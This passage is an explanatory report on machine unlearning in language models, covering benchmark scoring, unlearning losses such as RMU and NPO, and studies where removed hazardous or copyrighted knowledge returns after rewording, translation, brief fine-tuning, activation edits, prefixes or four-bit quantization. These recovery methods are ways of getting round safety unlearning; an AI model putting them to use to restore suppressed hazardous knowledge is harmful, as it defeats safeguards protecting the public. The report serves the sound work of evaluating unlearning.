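# What Knowledge Recovered After Unlearning Shows About Knowledge Benchmarks

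## Knowledge benchmarks, unlearning and what a recovered answer could show

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some part of its training data. For large language models, this usually involves a short period of extra training that makes the model less likely to reproduce chosen texts or facts. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the idea to privacy law and the need to delete particular records from systems already in use. Developers now also try to remove copyrighted books and hazardous scientific knowledge. They mostly check the result by comparing the model's scores before and after unlearning on a knowledge benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers.

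*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a harmless fact as its running example: the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Suppose a model answers "Oasis" when asked which famous band first played there. A developer unlearns the fact, and the model now names another band. Then someone rewords the question, rounds the model's weights to save memory, or trains the model for a few minutes on something else, and the model answers "Oasis" again. Its score on this question has gone from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The developer will have taken the 0 as evidence that the fact was gone. That may have been correct if the small change put the answer back, but if the fact was in the weights the whole time, the 0 measured something other than whether the fact was gone.

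### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

Most knowledge benchmarks use multiple choice, because a fixed set of options makes marking precise and repeatable. Two common ways of marking an item can give very different results.

Under letter scoring, the prompt lists the question and the options with their labels, A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters and takes the highest as its choice. Text scoring, which many papers call cloze scoring, leaves the options out of the prompt. The evaluator appends each answer text to the question in turn and computes how probable the model finds it as a continuation. The model never sees the alternatives side by side, so their order cannot matter. Long answers do lose out, since every further word multiplies in another probability below one, and evaluators therefore usually divide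 by length, as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) explains. In one version that *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) sets out, the score of answer $a_i$ to question $x$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\log P_\theta(a_i \mid x)}{|a_i|}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability under a model with weights $\theta$ and $|a_i|$ is the answer's length in characters. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice.

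Either way, each question contributes 0 or 1. Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the next most likely answer 0.35. After unlearning, those probabilities are 0.36 and 0.37. Neither has changed by more than 0.04, but the score for the question drops from 1 to 0.

Random guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 40% therefore corresponds to knowing one answer in five, and a score of 25% to knowing none, so unlearning researchers treat a fall to about 25% as success. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *The WMDP Benchmark* from four-option questions on hazardous subjects. They reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need.

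However, the formula assumes that the model either knows the answer and gives it or picks at random. A model can also rule out two implausible options and guess between the remaining two, which raises its score even though it doesn't know the fact. It can also favour a position on the list. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports results for eight small models on HaluEval, a test in which the model chooses between a correct and a made-up answer. Under letter scoring, SmolLM2-135M almost always picked the first option, so it scored 97.5% when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when it always came second. Under text scoring it got 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

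They mainly studied quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. They rounded a larger model from the same family, SmolLM2-1.7B, to four bits and measured the change in its score on the same 2,000 items. Under text scoring, the score rose by 9.8 points with length correction and by an insignificant 0.8 without it. Under letter scoring, it fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when they averaged over both orders of the options. Across 64 such comparisons, the changes under letter scoring and text scoring correlated at 0.10, whereas measurement noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77.

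All these models have fewer than two billion parameters, and small models are known to handle lettered options poorly, so the effect may well be smaller in the larger models that unlearning researchers tend to use. On a set of easy science questions, four of the eight models did better with letters than with text, while three others dropped to chance with letters. The drop to chance is a problem for unlearning research because a model can score at chance with letters and still rank the correct answer text first more often than chance would allow. If an unlearning procedure damages the step from answer to letter, the benchmark score drops to 25% whether or not the model has lost the facts.

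### How unlearning changes a model

An unlearning experiment starts by dividing the training data into a forget set, which holds the texts or facts that should go, and a retain set, which holds what the model should still know afterwards. The original model has learned both. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal outcome as a model that behaves like one trained only on the retain set. This report calls that comparison model the never-trained model, though many papers call it the "retrained" or "retain" model. Training it from scratch would be the clean way to unlearn anything, but this is prohibitively expensive for a large model, so developers adjust the original model instead.

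Most of them do it by minimising a sum of two losses. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second term. The methods differ chiefly in what they put in the first. Gradient ascent, the oldest, runs ordinary training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives to the correct text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent lowers it, by minimising

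$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average and $F$ is the forget set.

This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability can keep falling forever. Halving the probability of "Oasis" reduces the loss by the same 0.69 whether the probability falls from one half to one quarter or from one in a million to one in two million. Training therefore keeps pushing the probability down at full strength long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Since the same weights are also used for grammar and every other fact, everything else degrades too. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. They ran gradient ascent by itself on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The model's general performance soon fell to zero and its output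 turned to gibberish.

Hence the retain term. Gradient difference, the simplest repair, adds ordinary training on the retain set $R$:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

A common alternative penalises the model when its predictions on the retain set differ from those of the original model. Without a retain term of some kind, the loss does not penalise a model for losing its English along with the targeted fact. The retain term counteracts this damage but does not remove its cause, because the first half of the formula still has no lower bound. In the TOFU experiments, gradient ascent with a retain term came closest to matching the model never trained on the forget set early in unlearning, then rapidly got worse, so a developer would have to guess when to stop.

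Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues took a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and kept only the rejected half:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied, example by example, by the weight

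$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{orig}}^{\beta}}$$

which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, an answer whose probability has dropped to a hundredth of its old value gets about 2% of the original push. With $\beta = 0.1$ it still gets 77%, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent. In a simplified setting, logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and only with its logarithm under NPO. The retain term still earns its place. When they raised its weight from 0 to 2, the model kept more of its general ability, as expected, and its answers on the forget set also came closer to the never-trained model's. Their conjecture is that the retain term preserves the shape of a sensible answer while the forget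 term spoils its content, which leaves fluent sentences with the wrong names in them. At a weight of 5 the forgetting got worse again.

All three formulas are functions of output probabilities, and their forget terms depend only on the wording in the forget set. A training step can make "Oasis" improbable by destroying the association between band and club, or by leaving the association intact and adding something downstream that blocks it. If both produce the same probabilities, the loss is the same. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO among the methods intended to remove knowledge rather than suppress an output, but they also review findings that many such methods may only suppress it in practice. A good match on a list of prompts does not establish removal either. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, reserve the term "exact unlearning"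 for a match between the trained weights themselves, over all the randomness of training.

### Stored and accessible knowledge

Psychologists have faced the same problem with human memory. A person who fails to recall a word from a list may have lost it from memory, or may still have it stored but be unable to retrieve it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if it is in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test, and designed an experiment to separate the two.

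They played word lists to 929 high-school students from the Toronto area. Each word or small group of words followed the name of its category, as in "professions: engineer, lawyer". After the list, half the students in each class got a recall sheet with blank lines, and the other half got a sheet with the category names printed on it. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the students given the names recalled 19.8 more words than those without, a gain of 126%. Both halves had learned the same list in the same way, so the difference could not come from what they had stored. The students without the names must have had many words in memory that they failed to write down.

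Category names might raise scores by helping people guess, so Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list with the smallest reliable gap. Students given category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average, right or wrong. Using published norms of how often each word comes to mind for its category, Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing would have made 0.16 of these words correct. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words, about ten times as much. They chose not to use a recognition test, in which students see the words and say which ones they remember, because it supplies the item and so cannot show that the person had stored enough to produce it. A multiple-choice benchmark also supplies the correct answer, so it has the same limitation.

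For language models, the corresponding terms are stored knowledge and accessible knowledge. Stored knowledge is information about a fact that is present in the weights, whether or not the model ever states it. Accessible knowledge is what the model states when asked in a given format, without any change to its weights. The two differ even in models that have not undergone unlearning. Calderon and colleagues wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in the article, and as known only if the model answered four different questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Most of the models did worse on reverse questions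 when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list.

A hundred-word passage contains clues, so models may have inferred some of the facts counted as "encoded". Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable endings and switched off reasoning for this test, but their evidence for storage is entirely behavioural because they never looked inside a model. Even if some of the facts were inferred, models still commonly fail to answer questions about facts they hold. An unlearned model's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was deleted.

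*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a case closer to unlearning, in which a model learned facts one after another until it could no longer answer questions about the early ones. The experimenters measured the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each lost fact, on a scale where 0 was the value before the model learned the fact and 1 the value just afterwards. Facts that the model had learned from repeated statements, and could no longer give in answer to any test question, still scored about 0.69. When the model failed, it mostly gave the newest fact instead, which had displaced the old one at the point of answering but left much of its trace intact.

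Stored and accessible knowledge are harder to separate in a network than in theory. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact under different task formats. If that holds generally, a model has something more like several partly separate copies of "Oasis, Boardwalk" than a single copy used by every format. Unlearning might destroy the copy used for direct questions and miss the one used for multiple choice. A correct answer in a new format would then prove that the fact was stored, but the benchmark's result would still have been correct for the format it used.

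### Four explanations of a returned answer

A recovery test is any procedure that tries to bring back answers that an unlearned model no longer gives. When a test succeeds, the natural conclusion is that the model had stored the answer all along, and the test restored access that unlearning had blocked. On this reading, the benchmark score measured accessible knowledge in one format, and treating it as a measure of stored knowledge was a mistake.

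But the model may have learned the answer from the test. This risk is clearest with relearning, in which the tester trains the unlearned model further and then asks the removed questions again. If the new training text mentions Oasis and the Boardwalk, a correct answer afterwards is not evidence that the model still held that knowledge before the retraining. Milder cases of this information injection are easy to overlook. A reworded question can contain a hint, and training on some facts from the forget set can reveal others that overlap with them.

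The test may instead have taught the model only the answer format. Suppose unlearning has left the model producing broken sentences, so it scores zero on a test that marks only the letter it writes. A little training on multiple-choice questions about cookery would get it writing letters again, and guessing alone would raise its score on the removed facts to 25%. If the score climbs well beyond 25%, we can infer that the model still held some of those facts, because cookery questions cannot supply the names of Manchester bands. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to extract what it already holds. Training that teaches the format but no facts is a good way to show that the model still held the facts it then recovers.

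Finally, the model may be able to work the answer out. A model that has lost this fact may still know that the Boardwalk was in Manchester and that Oasis came from there, which is enough to choose Oasis when the other three options are London bands. Calderon and colleagues found a small group of facts of roughly this kind, which models could not supply from the original passage but could answer once they were allowed to reason. Deleting one fact does not delete related facts, and a model never trained on the deleted fact would make the same inference from them.

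Several of these explanations could apply at once. In a benchmark of a thousand questions, each could account for part of a rise from 25% to 60%, and the raw score after the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The recovery fraction

Tulving and Pearlstone could compare their two groups because both were treated identically until the recall test. Rewording a question meets that condition exactly, since the tester can put both wordings to the same weights. Relearning and quantization change the weights, whose contents are in dispute, so those experiments need a control model that goes through the same change but was never trained on the facts. Any improvement in the control's answers comes from teaching, format or inference.

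The recovery fraction puts the comparison into one number. Let $U$, $N$ and $O$ be the scores of the unlearned, the never-trained and the original model, each taken after the same recovery test. Then

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{U - N}{O - N}$$

The two cases below use invented figures for illustration. In both, the unlearned model scores 27% before the test and 60% after a short relearning run.

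| | Original model | Unlearned model | Never-trained model | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 70% | 27% | 30% | −0.08 |
| After the test, case A | 72% | 60% | 36% | 0.67 |
| After the test, case B | 72% | 60% | 58% | 0.14 |

Someone who tested only the unlearned model would report the same large recovery in both cases. In case A, the relearning text taught the never-trained model very little, so most of the recovered answers must come from something the unlearned model retained. In case B, a model without the facts did almost as well after the same training, so the test had mostly taught the facts. Blind guessing does not change the fraction, at least under the simple formula given earlier, because it scales the numerator and the denominator by the same three quarters.

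A value near 1 means that, under this test, the unlearned model performs like a model that has not undergone unlearning. A value of 0 means that it does no better than a model that never learned the facts. This is the hoped-for result, but it only applies to the test used. Tulving and Pearlstone remarked that stronger cues than theirs might well have helped people recall more words, and a stronger recovery test might likewise recover more facts from the model.

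A value below 0 means the unlearned model does worse than the never-trained model. Unlearning may have damaged its general ability to answer questions, or it may have trained the model to avoid the correct option in particular. A model can reliably avoid the right answer only if its weights still contain information that identifies it, so a score far below the never-trained model's can itself be evidence that a trace of the fact remains. Values somewhat above 1 are also possible, usually because of noise.

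The fraction becomes unreliable when $O$ and $N$ are close together. On a thousand four-option questions, luck alone moves a guessing model's score by about 1.4 points in either direction. That shifts the fraction by only about 0.035 when the original and never-trained models are 40 points apart, but by 0.35 when they are 4 points apart. If a relearning run teaches every answer to every model, the gap is zero and the fraction is undefined. This is appropriate, because such a test cannot distinguish a model that had forgotten from one that had not.

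The harder practical problem is obtaining $N$, the never-trained model. A researcher who invents facts, teaches them to a model and then removes them can easily train a second model without them. For knowledge that a model absorbed from the open web, nobody may know which documents it came from, as Xu and colleagues point out, and training a model without those documents would cost as much as training the original. Experimenters studying such knowledge have to find a stand-in for $N$ or do without one.

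## Hazard questions answered again after rewording or brief unrelated training

Language models learn hazardous science from the open web, so researchers who remove it from a model have no version that was never trained on it, and can usually compare the unlearned model only with the original. They have still learned a good deal about what a low score on the main hazard benchmark means, mostly by finding how little it takes to raise the score again.

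### What WMDP measures

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on its 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Questions about actual weapons would have helped the people the benchmark is meant to hinder, so the writers chose material that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and they dropped whatever the experts flagged as sensitive. WMDP therefore measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly, even for an ordinary model.

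Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a low score than from a high one. They write that a model with a high score may still be safe because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They infer from a low score that a model lacks the knowledge, which is reasonable if the model was never trained on the subject but needs separate support if the model was altered to lower its score.

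### How representation misdirection works

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), named CUT in early versions of the paper. RMU interferes with the model's activations, whereas gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of certain words in the output. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes to the next layer.

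The developer first chooses a layer $\ell$ and draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. Text from the forget set $F$ then runs through the model. At each token $t$, the forget loss measures the squared distance between the activation at that layer, $M_\theta(t)$, and a stretched copy of the random vector:

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert^2\right]$$

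Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens and the constant $c$ sets how far to stretch. If training drove this loss to zero, every token of a virology paper would produce the same long, meaningless vector. The retain loss holds activations on the retain set $R$ close to those of the original model:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{orig}}(t)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

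Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$ and adjusts only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

For biology, Li and colleagues took the forget texts from research papers behind the benchmark questions. They didn't train on the questions themselves because they wanted a method that works on a whole subject from limited samples. They took the retain texts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because texts unlike the forget set would not lead the model to relearn what it was supposed to lose. They had prepared retain texts on general biology, but RMU worked better without them. They did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure that the safety gain would justify the damage to useful knowledge.

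On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, although it dropped sharply on the virology and computer security questions.

The formula gives no reason to think that the facts are gone. Every layer after $\ell$ keeps its original weights, so any facts held there survive, but those layers receive unusable input. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that once a hazardous term appears in the prompt, RMU also distorts the activations of all later tokens. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model picks its letter after the last of those tokens, so we should expect a score near 25% whether or not the facts survive.

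Li and colleagues looked for surviving knowledge. Small classifiers trained on the activations recovered the answers only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer, testing one biology and one cybersecurity prompt on a larger model, Yi-34B. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. They took the classifier result as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information, but conceded that a method that changes three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

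### Rewording and worked examples

If certain terms trigger the distortion, other wording might avoid it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) ran several tests that leave the model's weights unchanged. They replaced jargon with common words, turned questions into poems, put filler text in front of them and translated them into other languages. They also tried five-shot prompting, which places five answered multiple-choice questions before the real one. These examples came from subjects such as law and physics, so they could show the format but could hardly reveal any virology.

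The study tested these techniques on RMU and on LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain texts, and reported that accuracy could rise more than ten-fold. The table gives the absolute figures for one of the study's two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "Best prompt" is whichever rewording or set of examples raised accuracy most. The share of questions answered comes from dividing overall accuracy by accuracy on answered questions.

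| Method and subject | Original model | Unlearned model | Unlearned, best prompt | Share answered, before and after | Accuracy on answered questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, biology | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 5%, 77% | 59%, 49% |
| RMU, biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 36%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| LLMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 2%, 38% | 51%, 47% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 18%, 60% | 34%, 27% |

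The two rises of more than ten-fold both occurred with LLMU. Doshi and Stickland report the larger one as 1,750%, but the final score was 17.8%, still below random guessing. Such ratios are large mostly because the starting scores were close to zero.

The starting score of 3% is far below chance for two reasons. Doshi and Stickland tuned most of their unlearned models until they found a version that scored under 20%, and they counted a question as wrong when the model gave no usable answer. Llama with LLMU answered only about one biology question in twenty because its answer format was broken.

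Results for Zephyr-7B show how much scores depend on how the answers are marked. Doshi and Stickland tested the RMU version released by Li and colleagues, which scored 14.6% on the biology questions. Łucki and colleagues tested the same version and got 29.9%, because they always took the most probable of the four letters as the answer. The two groups worded their prompts slightly differently, but the gap is about what we would expect from a model that answers only 37% of the questions.

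So a large part of the increase in the table comes from models that started answering again. That can't fully explain the result for LLMU on biology. Translating the questions into Hindi brought overall accuracy to 37.4% even though unanswered questions still counted as wrong, and guessing could not have brought it above 25%. Translating a question doesn't add the answer to it, so at least some of the facts must have stayed in the weights.

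With RMU, by contrast, the reworded prompts got Llama to answer twice as many biology questions, but it answered them with 30% accuracy, not far above chance. Doshi and Stickland concluded from a significance test that the models' answers were not random, so the models still showed some knowledge, but not much. On this evidence alone, someone could reasonably have concluded that RMU had removed most of the knowledge it targeted.

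Doshi and Stickland then trained the same models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. The Llama model unlearned with RMU reached 72.0% on biology, a point above the original, and the Zephyr model with RMU reached 65.7%, against 66.3% before unlearning. Models unlearned with LLMU recovered just as completely. In a parallel experiment that had removed biology as a whole, 100 steps were usually enough for recovery. For RMU, rewording the questions had been far too weak a test to detect the remaining knowledge.

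### Training on a handful of samples

A thousand steps of web text may contain some relevant biology. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on much less data, starting at five samples. They compared RMU with NPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method NPO derives from, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers. Here the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was the correct option. Few people would expect refusal training to delete facts, so the DPO model gives an idea of how a model that only suppresses its knowledge performs on the same tests. All figures are accuracies on the biology questions, on which the original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

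| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or refusal training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After training on five forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After training on ten retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| With one direction per layer removed | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| With a fixed prefix before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The first row gives reason to doubt that a low score means missing knowledge. A model trained only to refuse scored lower than either unlearned model, even though the evaluators ignored refusals and looked only at the four answer letters.

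The 62.4% score after five samples comes from training on forget-set text, which may have taught the model something relevant. The ten retain-set samples are a better test because they cover general biology and exclude the hazardous topics. Training on them raised the RMU model's score to 61.6%, within three points of the original model's, and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. RMU was meant to remove the knowledge, yet further training reversed its effects more completely than it reversed those of refusal training.

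The NPO model scored lowest of the three on all four recovery tests. Łucki and colleagues interpreted this resistance as a sign of deeper unlearning. But the NPO model had also lost six points on MMLU, and training on 1,000 retain-set samples fully restored all three models.

The methods in the last two rows don't change the weights. For the first, Łucki and colleagues computed the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at each layer, and removed that direction while the model was running. For the second, they searched for a string of text that helps on six benchmark questions and put it in front of every question in the benchmark. Because the same direction or string is used for every question, neither can contain the answers to hundreds of them.

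### Related but harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked what happens when the training text is close to the forgotten subject but doesn't contain the answers. They picked 15 WMDP questions, collected public articles on the topics, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. They then used a language model to remove anything that gave an answer away.

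They also had the models answer 70 questions in their own words, without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Unlearning by adjusting a small set of added weights lowered the average to 1.67 with gradient ascent and to 1 with NPO. Relearning raised those averages to 5.2 and 5.08.

Free-text questions remove the 25% score that guessing gives on four-option questions, but their grades may partly reflect fluency. The grader used a general prompt for judging the quality of a chatbot's replies. It may well give a middling grade to an answer that is fluent and relevant but wrong, while the broken output of an unlearned model gets a 1. Some of the rise from 1 to 5 could therefore come from restored fluency, and we can't tell how much from the averages.

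A second experiment has a better control. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on the fictional writers in the TOFU benchmark, used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of them, and retrained the model on question-and-answer pairs that mention only one book by each. They then asked for the other titles. The unlearned model recovered titles in 20% to 40% of cases, depending on how long they retrained it. A model that had never learned about the writers produced none after the same retraining, so the retraining text did not supply the titles. They counted the answer "The Whispering Heart" as a failure because the right title was "The Whisper of Hearts".

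Researchers studied the effect using lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model no longer produced the pair. They retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony", and it began to add "Mark" again. When the pair had occurred seven times in each list, retraining recovered it in 100% of trials. With three occurrences it did so in 23%, and with one in none. Unlearning had made both names improbable without breaking the link between them, so strengthening one brought back the other. Retraining on gibberish recovered the pair in only 9% of trials, so related text helped a great deal here.

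Some attempts to recover answers failed. More thorough unlearning made recovery harder, and so did too much retraining. In a test on the Harry Potter books, a model that had unlearned the name Hermione Granger gave it again after 400 training steps on passages without her name, but after 1,600 steps it answered "Dolores Umbridge". A tester who had tried only the longer run might have concluded that the name had been removed.

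The most important failure for WMDP is that Hu and colleagues easily got an RMU model to answer multiple-choice questions again through relearning, but could not effectively get it to complete sentences. Similarly, the best of Łucki and colleagues' prefixes restored most of the multiple-choice score but not necessarily coherent conversation. The surviving knowledge may be enough to recognise an answer but not to produce one, or the distortion may still garble longer output after the model can pick a letter. Either way, although the low score understated what the model had stored, the recovered score overstates what a malicious user would get from it.

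### What a few samples could have taught

If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 29.9% on the 1,273 biology questions means it knows about 80 of the answers, and 61.6% means it knows about 620. The model would have had to learn the additional 540 or so from ten passages on general biology that don't cover those subjects, so learning from the passages can't be the main explanation for the increase.

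The unrelated training could more plausibly have repaired the models' handling of the answer format. The NPO and DPO models trained on retain-set samples that were themselves multiple-choice questions, so they practised choosing a letter. The RMU model trained on text from biology papers, and Doshi and Stickland's models trained on ordinary web pages, neither of which offers much practice with lettered options. For these models, "format" has to mean the whole process from reading a question to using the information in the later layers.

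If the training had restored only the model's ability to answer in the test's format, and the facts were gone, the score would have stayed near 25% instead of rising above 60%. The training probably did restore the format, but the score rose that far because the facts were still there.

We still don't know how many of those facts were hazardous. General biology and some skill at ruling out options would also help with WMDP questions, so a never-trained model might score well above 25%. Łucki and colleagues didn't report the original model's score after the same extra training, so we calculate the recovery fraction using its earlier score of 64.4%. If a never-trained model would score 25%, the fraction for RMU after ten retain-set samples is 0.93. If it would score 50%, the fraction is still 0.81, because the restored model scores so close to the original. For NPO, the fractions are 0.70 and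 0.19. The evidence that RMU left the knowledge in place is therefore strong even without a never-trained model, but the conclusion about NPO depends heavily on how such a model would score.

Li and colleagues intended RMU mainly for models that users can reach only through a company's servers, and said it does not stop relearning in openly released models. A low score is more informative for models behind a company's servers, because most users can only send prompts. But translating the questions was enough to get around LLMU, and some companies let customers train hosted models on their own data.

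### Methods built to resist relearning

More recent methods aim to make the change itself harder to reverse. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, broke a model's activations down into independent directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. They found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the greatest variation, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. Their simplified analysis puts the share that relearning recovers along direction $k$ at roughly

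$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a positive constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover equally far. Their method, minor component unlearning, takes the high-variance directions out of the activations before it computes the unlearning loss, which pushes the change into the slower ones.

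The test of the new method used the cybersecurity part of WMDP-Deduped, a version of the benchmark without overlapping questions. Each unlearned Llama-3.1-8B model was retrained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the rest. The original model scored 57.6%. Plain RMU rose from 28.7% to 54.6% after relearning, and adding only the new method barely lowered the final score, to 53.9%. The best result came from combining the new method with two earlier techniques, one that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values and one that filters the weight updates. That model rose only from 25.9% to 31.6%, and it lost less than half a point on MMLU. With the two earlier techniques alone, the final score was 37.2%.

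This is a large improvement over RMU under a tougher test than ten biology passages. But the method's own developers reported the figures, and RMU also looked resistant when its developers first tested it. Łucki and colleagues later raised the RMU model's score by 24 points by adapting the kind of prompt search that had failed against it. Xiao and colleagues argue that relearning can't reliably reconstruct the low-variance directions even with unlimited steps, because its updates along them average out. But their formula by itself predicts only that recovery will take longer, and a model whose facts return slowly still has them stored.

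## Book and news facts that return when weights are rounded to four bits

Rounding a model's weights gives it no new text, unlike relearning experiments, where the text might have taught the model the facts it seems to recover. People who run language models on limited hardware often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of NPO, tested whether unlearning survives this rounding. It survived at 8 bits, but at 4 bits most of the removed material came back.

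### Two collections of text and a model that never read them

The experiment used the benchmark from *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which has two collections, News and Books. In News, the forget and retain sets are random splits of BBC articles collected after August 2023. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set comes from a fan-written encyclopedia about them.

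Three of the scores matter here. To measure verbatim memory, the evaluator gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares its continuation with the real one. To measure factual memory, the evaluator asks questions that GPT-4 wrote about the same texts, such as what Aunt Petunia tells her son (that there's more in the frying pan). To measure utility, the evaluator asks the same kind of questions about the retain set. All three scores run from 0 to 100 and use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The model can't guess from a list of options, but partial overlap earns partial credit, so even a wrong answer can score above zero.

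MUSE also has the comparison model that research on hazardous knowledge lacks. Lee and colleagues started from models that had not been trained on the texts. Llama 2 came out before the news articles did, and the training data for ICLM-7B exclude the novels. They trained one copy of each on both the forget set and the retain set to produce the original model, and another on the retain set alone to produce the never-trained model.

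On Books, the model that was never trained on the books scores 28.9 for factual memory. Some of that must be chance overlap in wording, and some presumably comes from the encyclopedia, which covers the same characters and events. A perfect unlearning method should therefore bring the score down to about 28.9, not to zero.

### What came back at four bits

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The table shows the Books scores at full precision, then at 4 bits.

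| Books | Verbatim memory | Factual memory | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Never-trained model | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
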